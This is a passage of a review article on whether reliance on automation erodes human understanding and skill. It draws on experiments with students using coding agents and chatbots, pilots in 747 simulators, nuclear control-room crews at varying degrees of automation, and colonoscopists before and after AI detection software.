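The estimate depends on an assumption that the experiment can't check, because the researchers randomly assigned who got the agent but not who understood their code. Students with high comprehension scores may have been better programmers in ways that a twelve-question background quiz missed, and so would have written better extensions anyway. The same problem also affects the paper's finding that agent users did worse than chatbot users whose first programs were equally accurate. Almost any student could produce an accurate game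 with the agent, but only the stronger ones could with the chatbot, so this compares average programmers with good ones. The chatbot users had also just spent up to 50 minutes working with the tool that everyone used for the extension, while the agent users got a five-minute warm-up.

### Reviewing the agent's edits

Agent users encounter the code mainly by reviewing edits. The six students who at some point let changes through automatically, by typing the next request without responding to the last edit, averaged 0.615 on the comprehension questions. The 20 who clicked a button to accept all changes averaged 0.664, and the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 0.777. Some students worked in more than one way and are counted in every group that applies.

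Reviewing file by file may help, but the students who did it also had better background scores (0.714, against 0.603 for those who let changes through). They still scored higher when the researchers adjusted for background, though seven people are too few to tell whether reviewing helps. Even these careful reviewers scored lower than the average chatbot user. If reviewing builds understanding, it seems to build less than writing does, at least when reviewing means clicking "Accept" on three files.

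Students' phrasing of their requests showed a similar pattern. About four in five requests copied the task description. The nine students who sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms, naming the element or function they wanted, averaged 0.743, while the 25 who sometimes copied averaged 0.654. The two groups had similar background scores. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 0.635. Shen and Tamkin's programmers did well when they asked for explanations, so the evidence for the advice to "ask the AI to explain" is mixed, and it comes from small, self-selected groups.

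### Finding faults in one's own code, AI-assisted code and a stranger's code

Oertel and colleagues tested whether people can find faults, which is closer to what an overseer has to do. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The three small tasks were removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program without AI, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition so that an easy task wouldn't favour one condition. Comparing participants with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in ability.

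The two programs that participants produced had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then planted four faults in each, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or a condition reversed, and five in a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had only read about. Participants had to find the faults by reading, without running the code or using AI.

| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
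|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent checking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found (model estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of marked faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The seconds per fault come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, its order and the participant's experience, and reduces the influence of a few very slow searches. One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison between self-written and unseen code. The results table shows that people took about 2.7 times as long to find a fault in unseen code as in their own.

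People clearly understood AI-assisted code better than a stranger's code, because they had learned something from asking for it, judging it and fitting it into the program. The difference between AI-assisted and self-written code is smaller and less certain. The time per fault was an estimated 22% lower for self-written code (p = 0.043), but the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 38%.

AI users saved much more time writing programs than they lost checking them. Writing a program took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average without AI and 14 minutes 31 seconds with it. Checking the AI-assisted program took half a minute longer. At that rate, a programmer would have to check the code about twenty times before the extra checking used up the roughly ten minutes saved.

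But people also missed more faults in AI-assisted code. Each program had four faults, and people missed an average of 0.8 in AI-assisted code and 0.46 in their own, a difference of roughly one fault for every three programs. Whether saving ten minutes is worth this depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. For a script that tidies up text, it probably is. For an invoice calculator that a company will run thousands of times, one missed fault could cost the company far more than ten minutes of a programmer's time. Programmers could spend some of the saved time searching more carefully, but the participants didn't seem to do this when they were writing their programs, as Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference in how much people tested with and without AI.

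Oertel and colleagues call this cognitive debt, the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to work on it safely. The term fits their result fairly well, since people saved time at first and lost some of it within the hour. The debt was small, and the experiment can't show whether it builds up over months of AI-assisted work on one large system.

### Memory or understanding?

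After the search, the researchers asked participants whether they had spotted each fault by remembering the original code or by reasoning. Participants said they had relied on memory for 59% of the faults they found in self-written code and 34% of those they found in AI-assisted code. For self-written code, that is about 2.1 faults per program from memory and 1.4 by reasoning, compared with 1.1 from memory and 2.1 by reasoning for AI-assisted code.

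So the whole advantage of self-written code came from faults that people recognised. This suggests that the gap would shrink as people forget the exact code. Programmers often return to code after weeks or months, but neither Balepur's team nor Oertel's tested anyone that late. The result doesn't prove that people reasoned equally well about AI-assisted code, because those who recognised a fault at once might also have been able to work it out, but never had to.

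Programmers may remember where their code is likely to go wrong long after they have forgotten the specific lines. Five participants said they had learned this from the mistakes they made while writing, and Shen and Tamkin also attributed their control group's better debugging scores to learning from mistakes.

Here too, results varied with how people used the assistant. Those who kept more of its code and copied more of the task description into their requests were slower to find faults. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people chose how to work, so it can't show that these habits slowed them down.

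The assistant was weak by current standards. It ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, and its first attempt at the grading task failed in all ten of the researchers' own trials. Participants who had AI for that task therefore had to correct its work, and probably learned from doing so. A stronger model would have left them less to correct, but its code might also have been closer to what they expected, and so easier to follow.

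### Studies that found no loss

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues had 15 graduate students add features to an existing web application of 3,818 lines. Each student built one feature without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside the code editor. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. On questions about the application, they scored 7.9 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.3 with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59).

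The title refers to the missing gain in comprehension. Students who passed more of the tests did not understand the program any better. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 on the questions, and said that the tool had reduced the job to copying and pasting its first solution. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by the same group, measured speed and behaviour but not comprehension. Its ten undergraduates worked 35% faster with Copilot but worried afterwards that they didn't know why its suggestions worked.

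In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add a registration feature to a larger codebase of nearly 250 files, which meant changing at least five of them. Some students could use ChatGPT, and the others had only ordinary web resources. The students then sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered detailed questions about the code. Afterwards, they all built a similar login feature with no outside help. Comprehension did not differ much between the groups.

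Alakmeh and colleagues argue that this average hides large differences between people. They sorted participants into "self-sufficient" developers, who understood and made the changes themselves, "understanding-gated" developers, who made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out, and "AI-steered" developers, who worked fast with AI, struggled without it and understood little. The categories are useful for describing how people work, but they are weak evidence that relying on AI lowers comprehension. The researchers defined the groups using the same recordings, performance measures and questionnaires that they then used to compare them, so some participants may have been classed as AI-steered partly because they understood the code poorly.

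*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. About half added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. The rest were then each randomly assigned one of these programs and extended it without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI.

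Borg and colleagues tested how easily newcomers could work with the code, not how well its original developers understood it. If AI-assisted code were generally harder to follow, the newcomers should have been slower with it, and they were not. So the losses that Balepur and Oertel found probably come mostly from people not having written the code themselves, and less from the code being obscure. But Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents were common, when developers still put together most of a program themselves. Their result may not hold for a system that agents have been extending for a year with little human editing.

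### Why the results differ

Three of Oertel's participants saw little or no difference between self-written and AI-assisted code on tasks this small, but expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. The results so far show the opposite. The two experiments that found a loss used a small game and single functions, while the two that tested the programmers who had done the coding and found no loss used much larger codebases. What the researchers asked about may explain this better than size does. Balepur and Oertel asked about the code that participants had just produced. Qiao asked mostly about an application that somebody else had written, such as which function to inspect if a form failed to reset. Students without Copilot hadn't written that code either, so they had less of an advantage over students who used it. Half an hour is also a short time to learn an unfamiliar application,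 and nobody learned it well, with or without AI.

The type of tool doesn't fully explain the results. Oertel found a loss with a chat assistant, while Alakmeh found none with another. The chat tools themselves differed too. Balepur's "chatbot" refused to write the program, whereas Oertel's chat assistant would produce all of it on request. Who writes the code seems to matter more than whether people work through a chat window. Agents write the most code for the user. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), an experiment with 24 developers, found that switching from Copilot's question-and-answer mode to its agent mode cut the time per task by 61.7%, and that developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. The experiment didn't measure comprehension, so Balepur's is the only one of these to test it with an agent.

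Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Alakmeh and colleagues had 21 people in two groups, which gave them less than an even chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Balepur found on purpose questions, so their result is weak evidence either way. Qiao and colleagues compared each student's scores with and without Copilot, which is a more sensitive design. If the two scores were moderately correlated, even 15 people would have given roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap that large. But every student worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they used it. That should have raised their scores with Copilot and could have hidden a loss.

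The best explanation for the differing results is that the studies measured different things. The loss of understanding is largest when people have to recognise their own code, moderate to large when they explain its purpose, and smaller when they search it for faults. It is absent, or too small for these studies to detect, when people predict the effect of a change or answer questions about code that existed before they started. People who have AI write a program miss much of the detailed knowledge they would have gained by writing it themselves. There is much less evidence that they also understand the surrounding system less well. No experiment has yet asked the same people about both the new code and the existing code, which would be the most direct way to check.

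In both groups of studies, programmers who checked the code more tended to understand it better. Qiao and colleagues split their students at the middle comprehension score and compared how they had worked with Copilot. Students in the upper half wrote or inserted code and then went back to look at the code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times in the lower half. The lower half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the upper half. Balepur's file-by-file reviewers had a similar advantage, but in both studies better programmers may have checked more in the first place. To find out whether checking improves understanding, researchers would have to assign people to do it, for example with interfaces built to make them engage with the code.

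### Do programmers know when they don't understand?

Programmers seem to have a rough idea of how well they understand their code, which could help them slow down when it matters. In Balepur's experiment, agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and they did understand less. Across both groups, people's ratings of how well they understood their code accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. Their ratings of how easily they could add features accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they did so.

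Oertel's participants rated their understanding before they knew they would have to look for faults. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per fault. But most people rated themselves near the top, and 18 of the 33 who gave ratings scored their self-written and AI-assisted programs the same. Another 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. Seventeen gave the AI-assisted program the top score, although participants missed a fifth of the faults in such programs. In interviews afterwards, they all agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. By then the researchers had revealed what the study was about, which may have encouraged that answer.

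When a manager asks engineers whether they understand a piece of AI-written code, a "no" is therefore stronger evidence than a confident "yes." The manager would learn more by having them find a planted fault or explain what a function is for, which would take a few minutes.

Knowing about the gap also doesn't make people close it. Balepur's students still preferred the agent. Even those who had used only the chatbot rated their wish to have an agent next time at 3.9 out of 5, and their wish to have the chatbot at 2.7. One agent user rarely reviewed the edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Ten of Oertel's participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." That is a sensible choice for a student in a two-hour experiment. Several participants said they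 make the same choice at other times when a task is simple or easy to verify, but write the code themselves when they want to learn something or keep control of a project.

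## Simulator experiments with pilots and plant operators

The programmers in those experiments used AI for an hour or two, whereas airline pilots have worked with automation for whole careers. In a simulator, researchers can switch the automation off or make it fail without endangering anyone. They can therefore test for deskilling as well as lapses of attention.

### What cockpit automation takes over

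An airliner has several automatic systems, which pilots can switch on and off separately. The autopilot moves the controls. The flight director calculates the control movements needed and displays them, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow its commands. The autothrottle sets the engine thrust. The flight management system stores the planned route, tracks the aircraft's position, calculates distances, times and fuel, and steers the aircraft along the route through the autopilot. Many airliners also have an alerting system, which warns the crew when an instrument fails and often recommends what to do.

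The autopilot and flight director mostly take over work that pilots do with their eyes and hands. The flight management system and the alerting system take over mental work, such as working out where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether a reading makes sense. Pilots are still supposed to do some of that thinking. When the flight management system calculates where to begin the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation, and when it turns the aircraft onto a new course, they should look at the chart. A pilot who did this on every flight would get regular practice at navigating, even with the automation on.

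### Sixteen pilots without their usual help

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, tracking which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

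Pilots who fly automated aircraft haven't stopped flying, so the 1971 result may not apply to them. In 2014, a team from NASA and two Californian institutions tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center, in a simulator that met the full-motion standard. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management system. Each flew for about five hours over two sessions, around an airport most had never used. A copilot working for the researchers did what the pilot asked but didn't offer advice or point out mistakes.

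To test hand-flying, the researchers left the route in the flight management system and removed the other assistance in stages. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach to the runway, and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The table shows how often they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

| | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
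|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 6% |

The researchers judged these skills mostly intact, which is fair for the arrival and the approach. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the group seldom left its course. The judgment is less convincing for the missed approach, where pilots got the speed wrong on 12 of 32 occasions without the flight director and on two of 32 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the results table is clear.

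The researchers then took away the flight management system. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, as all of them had once learned to do and none of them still practiced. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, and fifteen flew to it without trouble. After that, things went worse:

- Four pilots failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing.
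- Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading on the missed approach.

Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without an error of this kind.

Overall, pilots made significant errors somewhat more often when navigating (on about 17% of tasks) than when hand-flying without the flight director (on about 10% of assignments), but the navigation errors were larger. When pilots missed an altitude while navigating by beacon, they missed it by 4,686 feet on average, compared with less than 1,000 feet when hand-flying. Four pilots read the correct altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then never descended to it. They evidently knew how to descend but had lost track of what they were supposed to do next.

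### When the instruments were wrong

For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the alerting system's warnings of instrument failures and introduced three faults. The pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, his heading indicator drifted, and a blockage in the system that senses air pressure made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
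|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Worked out the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or nearly stalled | 75% | 38% | 94% |

The pilots almost always noticed a problem, but they were much less reliable at the next step, comparing the suspect instrument with others. About a third of them didn't look at the correct altimeters and heading indicators elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude.

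Even good pilots had little information to help them with the airspeed fault, because no display showed the correct value. All but one followed the false reading until the control column began to shake, which warns that the aircraft is close to a stall. On the first warning, 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had solved the problem by the second warning, while the others received between four and thirteen warnings.

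Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, but they did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest this is because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

### Why thinking skills faded more than hand skills

One explanation is that the two kinds of skill decay differently. A pilot who has practiced scanning and steering for thousands of hours does them without conscious effort. Navigating by beacon requires repeatedly recalling a procedure, fitting it to the situation and deciding what to do next, and no amount of early training seems to make that automatic. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected the hand skills of long-serving supervisors to decay badly. These pilots better fit her claim that people can easily retrieve only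 the knowledge they use often.

Another explanation is that the pilots had practiced their handling skills more than their thinking skills. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, and none practiced beacon navigation. The NASA experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of the type of skill, but the 1971 experiment largely can, because its pilots didn't practice at all for four months and their thinking skills still declined much more than their handling skills. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the type of skill matters.

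The pilots could still have kept up their navigation by following what the flight management system was doing. An experimenter checked this by asking them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 20.0% of the answers with the autopilot on, 11.7% when pilots flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew without either. Automation is meant to give pilots more time to follow the flight, but these pilots spent part of that time thinking about other things.

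Pilots whose minds wandered more made more errors when navigating by beacon (r = 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (r = 0.76). The researchers suspect that habitual mind-wandering had deprived these pilots of the practice that active monitoring provides. With 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause is also uncertain. Pilots who find navigation difficult may follow the computer less closely because they get less out of it, and pilots whose minds wandered in the simulator may have been tired that day.

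The experiment's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. The researchers tested no pilots who had flown similar hours with little automation, and they had no earlier scores for the pilots they did test. Pilots in 1975 might have made some of the same errors when flying an unfamiliar approach with a copilot who wouldn't speak up. Deskilling is still the most likely explanation for much of the navigation result. The pilots had spent about a quarter of their flying time, several thousand hours each, in aircraft without a flight management system, and they could hardly have flown those hours while missing altitudes by thousands of feet. But this is an inference from their careers and their own accounts of their training, and it can't show how much skill they had lost.

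The error rates also don't measure how often an airliner would get into trouble, since a real copilot would catch many of these mistakes. These pilots had first learned to fly thoroughly by hand, and the researchers warned that their findings, including the good results for hand-flying, might not hold for pilots whose training emphasized it less. If pilots who have always flown with a flight management system navigate poorly by beacon, it would be because they never developed the skill.

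### What pilots knew about the automation itself

A pilot who keeps the automation on has to understand what it will do. In the table of hand-flying errors, speed errors on arrival were most common when pilots steered by hand but left the autothrottle on. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the researchers wondered whether pilots understood the autothrottle when they used it without the autopilot.

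Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, directly tested pilots' knowledge of a flight management system. The system had many modes, settings that determined what it controlled and which target it used. Pilots could change altitude in at least five ways. The system also changed modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reached a target altitude or when a pilot requested a climb too steep to continue safely. To predict what the aircraft would do, a pilot had to know which mode was active and what would end it.

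Surveying pilots about such a system is unlikely to reveal what they don't know, so Sarter and Woods tested them in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. They first collected pilots' reports of surprises and watched other pilots convert to automated aircraft. They used the problems they found to design an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with situations that would expose specific misunderstandings. Of the twenty airline pilots who flew it, fourteen had flown automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor acted as copilot and air traffic controller, and an observer recorded what the pilots did. During quiet stretches, the pilots answered questions about what the system would do next.

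Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven less routine tasks.

Shortly before take-off, the 20 pilots explained how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's autothrottle keeps pushing the thrust levers forward, so a pilot who pulls them back has to disconnect the autothrottle or the levers will advance again. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and three of them realised their mistake when asked about it. Of the four who included it, one thought it was only standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

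Later, with the aircraft locked onto the radio beams that guide it to the runway, the pilots had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller ordered them to turn away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, which could delay them if they really had to avoid other traffic.

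The experimenters also cut off the beam that guides the descent. Its indication disappeared from a display the pilots were looking straight at, but some took several minutes to notice. About half could say what the loss would do to the aircraft at that height, and 15% could say what it would do lower down. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a fault.

### Why routine flights hid the gaps

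Experienced pilots had flown for years with these gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Earlier surveys of pilots had suggested fewer and milder problems than appeared in the simulator, which Sarter and Woods saw as a sign that the pilots were overconfident.

Part of the reason is that pilots can do the job with a few familiar methods that use only a small selection of the system's features. When the work became complicated or rushed, they could switch to a simpler control panel with fewer surprises. Situations that would have exposed their misunderstandings were rare. When the system did behave unexpectedly, its displays did little to explain why, so pilots learned less from the surprise than they could have.

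The comparison between experienced and newly converted pilots supports this account. Five of the six newcomers at some point entered a new target and forgot to activate the mode needed to reach it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Five newcomers also had difficulty programming an unplanned descent to avoid traffic, while none of the experienced pilots did. Yet the two groups differed clearly on only three of the tasks. As Bainbridge would expect, pilots learned from the automation's everyday behaviour, so a thousand hours of flying had taught them much of what ordinary flights require but little about abandoned take-offs or lost beams.

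The scenario concentrated on known trouble spots, so the proportions don't mean that the pilots were ignorant of most of what the system does. Several answers were also only descriptions of what the pilots would do. A pilot who really abandoned a take-off might feel the levers moving under his hand and hold them back, although Sarter and Woods doubted that someone who didn't expect the movement would react in time. The aircraft is also more than thirty years old.

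The study doesn't show deskilling either, because nothing suggests that these pilots had ever understood the parts they were missing. Sarter and Woods blamed displays that hide what the system is doing and training that teaches facts without practice in using them. Some pilots could recite how a mode works but failed to apply that knowledge in flight. Better design and teaching could fix these problems, but more automation would add modes to learn and give pilots fewer chances to learn the rare ones.

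### How much to automate

In control rooms, researchers have asked more generally whether the harm grows with the amount of automation. They divide a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms, diagnose the condition, recommend a treatment, and run the pump that delivers it. A machine can also do more or less within a stage. For example, it might list several options, choose one unless a person objects, or decide alone.

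A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage or extends to later stages. This ranking is only rough, because it doesn't determine whether a machine that makes a whole diagnosis is more or less automated than one that makes half the diagnosis and also recommends a treatment.

The usual claim is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes things worse when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is called the lumberjack effect because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The suspected cause is a loss of situation awareness, the knowledge of what is going on in the system and where it is heading. Someone with low situation awareness is said to be "out of the loop".

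In 2014, Wickens and colleagues tested the claim by pooling 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured too many different things to average directly, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and again by outcome. They then compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, which need a small correction, it is

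τ = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If every increase in automation improved performance, τ would be 1. If every increase made performance worse, it would be −1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
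| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation during routine work is well established, but the evidence of harm is weaker. Of the nine experiments that switched the automation off, five found that people coped worse after more automation, three found essentially no difference, and one found the opposite. The average results for breakdowns and for awareness are statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would give p-values of about 0.06 and 0.10. Because the method uses ranks, it can't show how much worse people did.

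The awareness figures come partly from experiments that asked people directly about the state of the system, but the meta-analysis also counted mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of low awareness. Saying that low awareness caused those mistakes is therefore circular. Flach and Dekker criticized the field's vocabulary for the same fault.

The meta-analysis also reported that the damage is greatest when automation goes beyond analysing information and begins to choose actions. This is plausible, because people who still have to decide what to do have a reason to keep up with events. It would also matter a great deal for AI agents. Six experiments tested automation that chose actions, but the published results show that only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. The average correlation with that performance, −0.90, therefore rests on two experiments.

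The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, usually working on simplified tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such results could predict how people handle complex real systems, because simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree.

### A test with licensed nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Eight crews used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through a sequence of checks and actions. Each crew completed a manual condition and three conditions with increasing degrees of automation, with a different version of the scenario each time.

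The crews began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves, which took about half an hour. One valve stuck open. The automation couldn't continue because the plant was no longer in the state that the next step required, and the operators had to notice this and close a second valve to block the leak. The researchers then introduced another disturbance, such as an electrical failure or a leak, and finally triggered an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events brought the relief valves back into use, so the crews had to deal with the stuck valve again while other problems accumulated.

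Contrary to expectations, Jamieson and Skraaning found no evidence that the degree of automation affected workload or how well the crews handled the failure, and situation awareness rose as automation increased. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested their claim. Their most important objection is that the valve stuck, but the procedure system itself never gave bad advice, left out a step or shut down. A system that helps people manage faults, and keeps working, might well help them manage a stuck valve. This is a good objection to the broad conclusion, but the experiment is still useful because people who oversee automation often have to handle equipment faults that the automation can't deal with. Another prominent defender of the trade-off accepted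 the stuck valve as representative of many real failures.

They also objected to the way the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The ratings suggest that automation didn't reduce the operators' understanding of what mattered, but they don't show that the operators were better informed about the state of the plant during events.

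The operators themselves reported more difficulty staying in the loop as the degree of automation rose. Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight because the questions bore so closely on the point in dispute. The ratings may partly reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system, and no measure of the crews' performance supported them. But before their performance suffers, experienced operators may notice that they have less margin for error.

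Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated a 94% chance of detecting an effect in this larger dataset, but that figure depends on the size of effect assumed, so they could have missed a smaller one.

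### What is still in dispute

The two sides are partly arguing about different situations, so both results can be true. In the laboratory experiments, the automation was taken away or gave wrong answers, and generally the people who had depended on it more did worse. In the nuclear experiment, the automation worked correctly while the plant malfunctioned, and trained crews did about equally well at every degree of automation. Neither side showed what happens when a procedure system gives a licensed crew a wrong instruction in a realistic emergency, where the two sides would differ most clearly.

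Other nuclear experiments are inconclusive. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures led to good performance and a lower mental workload but reduced situation awareness. This agrees with the meta-analysis and contradicts the awareness result from the licensed crews, but it doesn't show that the loss of awareness would have harmed responses to a failure. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated emergency with computer-based procedures, and focused on workload. Workload is a poor guide to understanding, since a job may feel easy to someone who has mastered it or to someone who has stopped following it.

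The question is becoming more pressing for plant designers. According to *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), operators of advanced reactors are under economic pressure to automate more than before, and researchers are building simulators to compare the options.

Even a realistic simulator has trouble reproducing surprise, which matters most. Most experiments make the automation fail several times within a session, and people get better at spotting failures after the first. A crew that has met one stuck valve will look for the next, even if the researchers shuffle the order of the conditions. Real automation may run for months without a serious fault, and Bainbridge's argument is about those months. Testing each crew on one unexpected failure would be more realistic, but it would yield only one result per crew, and few plants can spare enough licensed operators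 for a large enough sample.

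## Doctors' unassisted performance before and after AI was introduced

Hospitals keep records of doctors' work from before AI arrived, so researchers can measure how doctors' unassisted performance changed afterward. NASA's researchers had no earlier scores for their pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Most of the evidence on doctors comes from colonoscopy, where researchers have compared how often doctors found growths without AI before and after they began using it.

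### Finding adenomas with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the colon, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. One main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor then decides whether it is a growth and what to do about it. The software can't mark growths the camera doesn't show, such as those behind a fold.

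The usual measure of how well doctors do this is

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

Patients whose doctors have higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to die of colorectal cancer later. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that this is because doctors with high rates inspect the colon thoroughly. But the rate also depends on the patients. In the Polish study described next, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. A doctor's rate can therefore fall because she misses more adenomas or because fewer of her patients have any.

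### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived so that doctors had time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

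Before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, working without AI, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the reason for the examination, and differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

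The centres differed a lot. The paper's counts give these unassisted rates:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, but an unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck and tends to fall when measured again. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as regression to the mean. Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could plausibly be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

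Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

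### Why the rate with AI matters

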